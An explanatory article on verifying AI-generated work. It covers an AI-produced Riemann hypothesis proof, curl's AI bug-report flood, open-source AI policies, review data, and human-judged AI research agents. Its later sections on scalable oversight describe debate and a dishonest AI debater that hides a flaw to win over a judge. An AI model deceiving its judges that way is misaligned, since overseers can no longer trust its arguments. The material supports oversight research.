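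*An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. Before the results were in, James Maynard told a newspaper that he was 98 or 99 per cent certain the proof was right. Since the statement has been matched and all these checkers agree, there is no serious reason left to doubt the formal theorem.

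### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge wrote in his note that he expected others to simplify the proof massively, "likely immediately". Volunteers started a project called rh-trim and found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the code. Most of the rest builds mathematical tools, many of which Mathlib lacked. Deleting everything that the main theorems never use shortened the code by only about 8 per cent, and the volunteers could not get the trimmed version to compile.

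On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two versions that Claude had rewritten. One has about 300,000 lines of code and plenty of explanation. The other has about 76,000, or 113,000 with comments and blank lines, which is still less than 1 per cent of the original. Sernau said he had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for shortcuts that crossed the boundaries between files, and then repackaged the result. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

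An author can shorten a formal proof freely because the checker will reject any version that is missing something essential. The original and shortened versions prove the same five theorems from the same three axioms, and several independent checkers have accepted both. An ordinary computer with 12 processor cores can build the shortened version in an hour or two. *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein finished checking it on 26 November.

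Sernau's team also used the Apache 2.0 licence, while Alpöge had released his code without a licence. One outsider, who was paying $100 for an AI subscription, said he had been about 70 per cent of the way to a short version when Anthropic released its own.

### What mathematicians object to

The checks established that the theorem is true but did little to explain why. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof does not answer it at all. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account first. Brian Conrad of Stanford found it "completely outrageous" to publish a proof without fully understanding it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* collects these reactions along with friendlier ones. Maynard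 thought the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it properly. Terence Tao expected the proof to take time to digest but noted that there is at least a human author to consult.

Granville and Conrad object to how Alpöge behaved, and they have a point, because he left the work of explanation to people who had not agreed to do it. But his release also let others begin shortening and explaining the proof within days, when they might have waited months for a polished paper.

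Radziwiłł's objection is harder to answer. In the past, only someone who could follow a proof could check it, so mathematicians usually got certainty and understanding together. Lean provides only the certainty, which is still valuable here because many results that mathematicians proved by assuming the Riemann hypothesis now hold unconditionally. But nobody can adapt the method to other problems without knowing how it works, unless they leave that to AI as well.

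The explanations have begun to appear. Root.cz describes an account by Rubinstein that sets out the basic argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by very large numbers but cannot be large. This is useful because, for example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies between −999 and 999 can only be 0. A version of Rubinstein's account dated 22 November runs to 265 pages and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results.

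Two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, follow the code step by step. AI wrote much of both, and no human has independently reviewed either one in full. Sernau also released his versions before any mathematician had read through them. Alpöge said on 23 November that he had been joking when he announced that a written version of the original proof would fill 250,000 pages, a figure many newspapers reported.

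The Clay Mathematics Institute has not recognised the solution. The Riemann hypothesis is one of its Millennium Prize Problems, and on 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved. To win the prize, a solution must be published in a qualifying outlet, wait at least two years, and be generally accepted by mathematicians, so even a paper published before the end of 2026 could not win before the end of 2028. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from before AI and, when it comes to awarding the prize, "We haven't decided", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

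### Hundreds of manuscripts, fewer than half with formal proofs

On 6 October, six weeks before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. *The Day Proofs Became Cheap* (therandomarchivist, 2026) gives the count as 719, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 research problems, and an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Only about 42 per cent of the main results came with formal proofs.

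Other mathematicians can go through the five steps for the results that have formal proofs, without trusting OpenAI. The remaining results need expert readers. If the same share of the manuscripts lacks a formal proof, that leaves about 420, and a specialist who needed a week for each would take about eight years to read them.

A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the paper published with it is correct. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, as a paper with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof do not correspond. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, no program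 has checked the paper's argument, which is the one people would read to learn why the theorem is true.

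## Reviewing AI-generated work that has no complete automatic check

Specialists have to read the OpenAI manuscripts that came without formal proofs. Programmers face the same problem every day, because tests can check only part of a change to a program. Somebody still has to decide whether the change is safe, useful and easy to maintain.

### What a valid report costs

Suppose a software project asks strangers to report security holes, and a volunteer needs 30 minutes to examine each report. If 15 per cent of the reports are valid, the volunteer spends 200 minutes for each valid one. If only 5 per cent are valid, that rises to 600 minutes. The effort of writing a report used to limit how many arrived, because few people would spend a day on a doubtful one, but someone with an AI model can now send ten in a morning.

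Valid reports create work too, because somebody has to fix the problem. If *N* reports arrive, each takes *t* hours to read, a share *p* is valid, and each valid one takes another *f* hours to fix, the total is

$$N\,(t + p f)$$

With invented numbers and five hours for each fix, better reports can mean a heavier load:

| | Poor reports | Better reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per month | 15 | 30 |
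| Share that are valid | 5% | 15% |
| Reading time per valid report | 600 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Total reading time | 7.5 hours | 15 hours |
| Total fixing time | 3.75 hours | 22.5 hours |
| All work | 11.25 hours | 37.5 hours |

With the better reports, the volunteer finds three times as many real problems per hour of reading. But the volunteer now needs more than three times as many hours, and may not have them.

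### From worthless reports to too many good ones

Something similar happened to curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on perhaps thirty billion phones, cars, televisions and other devices. According to Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*, the project's *bug bounty*, which rewarded people who found security holes, paid out more than $100,000 over seven years, but the share of valid reports eventually fell below 5 per cent.

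According to the news site LWN, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, first tried to discourage worthless AI-written reports without closing the bounty. He added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, and people answered honestly for three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project shut down the bounty on 1 February 2026.

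In March curl returned to HackerOne, the website where it had previously received reports. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16 per cent were valid, a slightly higher share than before AI reports became common. Nearly all submissions still showed signs of AI use.

Stenberg, who posts as bagder, was asked what the project had changed. He answered that it had changed nothing and that the tools had improved. The end of the payments may also have driven away people who were only after money. But people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend, and those projects are unlikely to have all just closed a bounty. Better tools are therefore the more convincing explanation.

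The good reports soon became a burden. Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026 mentions 18 reports that arrived within 24 hours, as many as the project used to get in two months. Stenberg (2026) explains in *The pressure* that the team has to verify each claim and judge how serious it is. If the claim is right, they write a fix, find out when the fault first appeared, and publish an explanation. He was already working more than his usual 50 hours a week, and his wife had begun to worry.

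The team then stopped accepting security reports for July, and Stenberg warned in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the team would ignore emailed reports too. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers, who look after the code and decide what goes into it, rested and caught up on other work. No customer complained. Stenberg didn't know whether attackers had used the time to exploit unreported holes, though he would have been surprised if they had.

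A pause doesn't remove the faults, however. Stenberg later announced that the release of 14 October would fix 22 security holes, one of them serious enough that the team brought the release forward by a few weeks. If a report like that had arrived in July, it would have waited until August, so a project that pauses reports should keep a way to report emergencies.

A "valid" finding can mean a security hole or any useful bug report. *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes 45 findings about curl from an AI scanner. Stenberg accepted five of them (11 per cent) as security holes. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. An organiser who counted only security holes would call this scanner a failure, although 41 of its 45 findings were useful. The remaining finding recommended a change that would have created the hole it warned about, which shows why somebody has to understand a suggested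 repair before accepting it.

### Whom should a project let in?

Most outside contributions to open-source software arrive as *pull requests*, proposed changes that a maintainer can accept ("merge") or reject. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, respondents estimated that about one pull request in four was low-quality or AI-generated, and close to one in three on projects with more than 50 contributors (Help Net Security, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, 2026). These figures are guesses, and they count good AI-written code together with bad code, so we can't use them to work out how much of the AI-written code was bad. About a third of the projects had a formal policy allowing AI assistance, and one in ten banned it.

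Godot, a free program for making video games, adopted strict rules for contributors in the summer of 2026. It rejects substantial AI-generated code and requires contributors to disclose smaller amounts, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Godot to ban AI-generated code contributions and tighten contributor policies*. Anyone with three or fewer accepted pull requests must ask permission before proposing a new feature, and is expected to start with bug fixes and documentation.

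Godot's reasoning is partly about the project's future maintainers. Maintainers used to accept that reviewing a newcomer's first attempts would take longer than doing the work themselves, because the newcomer might learn and eventually become a maintainer. Hackaday's *Godot's New Contributing Policy Adds Barriers For AI Slop* (2026) notes that people who merely pass on an AI model's output often have no interest in learning, and that an autonomous agent may be incapable of a useful discussion.

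In April 2026, the Linux kernel took nearly the opposite approach. It accepts AI-assisted code if contributors disclose that they used AI, and it holds them responsible for any faults. This policy allows good AI-assisted work, but it depends on contributors being honest, and curl's experience with its form gives little reason to expect that they will be. In the Linux Foundation survey, about one in five contributors never mentioned using AI.

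Other projects have gone further than Godot. Danjou reports that tldraw, a drawing tool, stopped accepting any outside pull requests, and that Ghostty, a program for typing commands, permanently bans people who send bad AI-generated code. In February 2026 GitHub, the website that hosts most such projects, let every project turn off pull requests or accept them only from chosen collaborators.

Any rule based on who sent the work will reject some good contributions. For example, a Reddit forum for open-source software banned AI-made projects and projects with only one contributor in October 2026. One developer complained that the ban could exclude a nine-year-old program built without AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Reddit’s r/opensource bans AI-made and AI-focused projects, also bans non-English speakers*. Godot's rule for newcomers seems better, because a stranger can earn trust with a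 small repair that a maintainer can read in ten minutes.

Many projects already accept AI-written changes with little human attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61 per cent, though a maintainer may have read some of them without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. A person other than the author had formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without traces of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces.

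That gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally in the analysis, so a few very active people probably account for it. When people do review AI-written code, they may also need more exchanges. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds than code written by people.

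### A company that doubled its pull requests

The most detailed evidence on review comes from a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged, and gave them a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

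AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools with that of coworkers in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI use raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. Starting to use the tools added only about 12 per cent, and most of the gain came with months of further use. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

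The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share of work devoted to new features and bug fixes also rose. This is good evidence that developers were not simply inflating the count to meet the target, for example by cutting their work into smaller pieces, though it doesn't show how useful the new features were.

The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the company also had more developers, while the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company filled the gap mainly with AI reviewers:

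| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there are now about 310. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to roughly 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more work than before but still falling behind.

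### What merge and revert rates can show

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged drifted down from 91 to 85 per cent, which they describe as essentially flat. The share that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to send a bug fix than a new feature.

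If AI-written changes had regularly broken the company's product, engineers would have had to revert many of them within days, and these figures would probably have shown it. Slower damage is much harder to see. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that nobody understands causes no reverts until somebody has to change it.

The merge rate is an especially weak sign of quality, because it measures the reviewers as well as the code. A reviewer who approves everything produces a merge rate of 100 per cent. The revert rate has a similar weakness, since people can undo only the mistakes they notice. Here is an invented example in which the code gets twice as bad and the revert rate stays the same:

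| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes with a serious fault | 40 (4%) | 160 (8%) |
| Share of faults that people notice | 50% | 25% |
| Reverts | 20 | 40 |
| Reverts per 100 changes | 2 | 2 |

We don't know whether anything like this happened at the company. It could find out by picking 100 merged changes at random from each period and having experienced engineers review them thoroughly, without telling them which period each change came from. That would take a few weeks of skilled work, which is little compared with what the company spends on AI. By April 2026, one AI tool alone cost it $856 a month for each developer who wrote pull requests.

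### When the old program supplies the tests

People have less to review when more of the goal is already in a form that a computer can check. One of the easier cases is the AI-assisted port of Bun in July 2026. Bun runs JavaScript programs, and the port moved its code from the programming language Zig to Rust.

The new version was supposed to behave like the old one, so existing tests could check much of its behaviour. A test that starts a web server and checks its reply works the same way whatever language the server is written in. When no test covers some behaviour, programmers can run both versions on the same input and compare the results. They can seldom check a new feature this way, because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

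Tests can still be wrong or incomplete, as some in SWE-bench were, and someone has to judge whether people can maintain the new code. But reviewers can concentrate on what the tests miss, such as security and readability, without first checking whether the program works at all.

### Two research papers that their judges rejected

Research is near the other end of the range. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model no longer resemble the data it learned from.

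Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the AI model, and additional computing for experiments. Nobody had published the answer, so the agent couldn't look it up. People who had written the original papers then judged the results as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand thought the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, so the engineering went much better than expected.

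The judges nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They had several reasons:

- *The evidence was too thin for the conclusion.* In the paper about changing data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. One judge called this "a huge leap".
- *The data were poorly chosen.* The agents relied on small sets of examples that they had picked or made up themselves.
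- *They gave up good ideas too early.* The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours.
- *The papers were hard to read.* The judges struggled to tell important findings from minor details. Both papers also broke the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for an automatic rejection.

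Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for the AI model unspent. Kirgis and colleagues didn't find that the agents had faked or hidden results. The agents dropped attractive claims when experiments failed to support them, and supplied code to reproduce every result. Rerunning this code would have confirmed the numbers but wouldn't have revealed that they didn't answer the question.

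The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human judges but listed serious problems alongside trivial ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment. The reviewers look promising because they correctly rejected both papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

Two papers are a very small sample, and judges who have spent months on one solution may be unfair to another. The judges also knew that AI had written the papers. But ordinary anonymous review has problems too. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same submissions disagreed on about a quarter of them. A second AI system, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on one of the two questions in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

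### Checking an argument one step at a time

A reviewer who can't judge a whole paper might still be able to judge one sentence of it. This is the hope behind *factored cognition*, the idea that people can do complicated thinking by splitting it into small tasks, each of which somebody can do without knowing the rest. If it works, people could check an AI system's long argument even though none of them could have produced it.

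Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested this with short arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was sound. In results published in 2020, the method exposed some false claims because the arguments for them contained an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was sound, even though the arguments had no more than about five steps. They would have many more chances to disagree in a longer argument.

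Length also makes random checks less useful. If one step in a 100-step argument is wrong, someone who checks ten steps at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding it, and would need to check 90 for a 90 per cent chance. If five steps are wrong, ten checks have about a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one. Sampling is therefore a good way to find out whether faults are common, but a poor way to check an argument that a single mistake can ruin.

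### Letting two AI systems argue

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way around this called *debate*. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person judges which is right. If one system presents a 100-step argument with a mistake in step 57, the other points to that step, and the judge has to check only that one. The method relies on the second system to find the flaw and on the judge to recognise it.

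"AI Safety via Debate" reports a simple test of debate using pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 per cent of the time when two AI debaters took turns choosing them, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The debaters could not lie about the pixels they revealed, which made the honest side's job easier than it would be in an argument about medicine or politics.

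Debate fails if the honest side knows that a mistake exists but can't find it. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this *obfuscated-arguments problem* in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. Similarly, it's possible to know that a number isn't prime without knowing its factors. If an odd number *N* is prime, dividing 2^(*N*−1) by *N* leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,051 the remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 can't be prime, but the remainder doesn't show that its factors are 83 and 97.

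Now suppose a dishonest debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains an actual factor. The honest debater can run the remainder test in under a second, so it knows that one of these statements is false. But it can't find the factors, so it has to guess which range to challenge. The dishonest debater then splits that range in two, and the honest debater has to guess again. After 20 rounds, the chance that it guessed right every time is about one in a million, so the judge will almost certainly end up looking at a true statement and side with the dishonest debater.

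In this example the honest debater could show the judge the remainder test. Someone who doubts a 200-page argument about a new drug's safety may have no such shortcut. They may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, such as conflicting results from earlier trials, and still be unable to find the mistake.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version called prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low. If the estimator gives each of 100 independent claims a 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is only about 37 per cent. If the prover has hidden a mistake so well that it can't find the mistake itself, it will struggle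 to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win in this way without needing much more computing than its opponent. The proof assumes that small changes in the estimates don't change the answer, and long chains of reasoning can easily break that assumption. In an argument with 100 independent steps, raising each step's chance of being correct from 99 to 99.9 per cent raises the chance that they are all correct from 37 to 90 per cent. The proof advances the theory, but it doesn't show how well the method works when people judge arguments about real research.

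In their 2025 tests of AI models as checkers, Zhou and colleagues also found that the models were less likely to recognise a correct answer when the problem was hard. When strong models had produced the answers, a much more capable checker helped little more than a small one on both the easiest and the hardest problems. In *LLM's Verification Problem*, mochenyang (2026) raises a more basic difficulty. If checking a task is almost as hard as doing it, as with a translation, it is unclear why anyone should trust the model that checks the work more than the model that did it.

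### A procedure for limited reviewing time

An organiser who receives more AI-generated work than people can read could proceed like this:

1. *Run every available automatic check first.* Contributors should send something a program can test, such as a script that triggers the bug they report or code that recalculates their results. If the script does nothing, the report can go back without using a reviewer's time.
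2. *Agree on the goal before the work starts.* For research, an expert can approve the question, the data and what would count as an answer. An hour spent talking to the personas agent when it stopped exploring might have been worth more than a full review six days later.
3. *Sort the rest by possible damage.* A person should read every change to passwords, payments or anything else that would be hard to undo. A spelling correction can usually go in unread.
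4. *Read a random sample of the low-risk work.* The sample should include submissions that an AI reviewer has approved, because otherwise nobody will learn what the AI reviewer misses.
5. *Accept only as much as people can handle.* The organiser can limit each contributor's open submissions, give newcomers small tasks first, or close for a month and keep an emergency address.

Suppose a project receives 200 changes a month and its reviewers have 40 hours to read them. Automatic checks reject 60. Of the remaining 140, 30 are risky and take an hour each to review. The other ten hours are enough to sample 20 of the 110 low-risk changes, at half an hour each. If five of those 110 are bad, the sample will include at least one bad change about 64 per cent of the time. When reviewers find one, they should read more work from the same source. A clean sample is only mildly reassuring, because even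 if 14 of the 110 were bad, one sample in 20 would contain none of them.

The limit on intake should also allow for the work that follows a good submission. In the security report example, if 5 per cent of reports are valid, each takes 45 minutes on average, including the fixes, so a team with 40 hours a month can handle about 53. If 15 per cent are valid, the average rises to 75 minutes and the limit falls to 32. A project whose contributors are improving may therefore have to take in fewer submissions, unless it finds more people to handle them.
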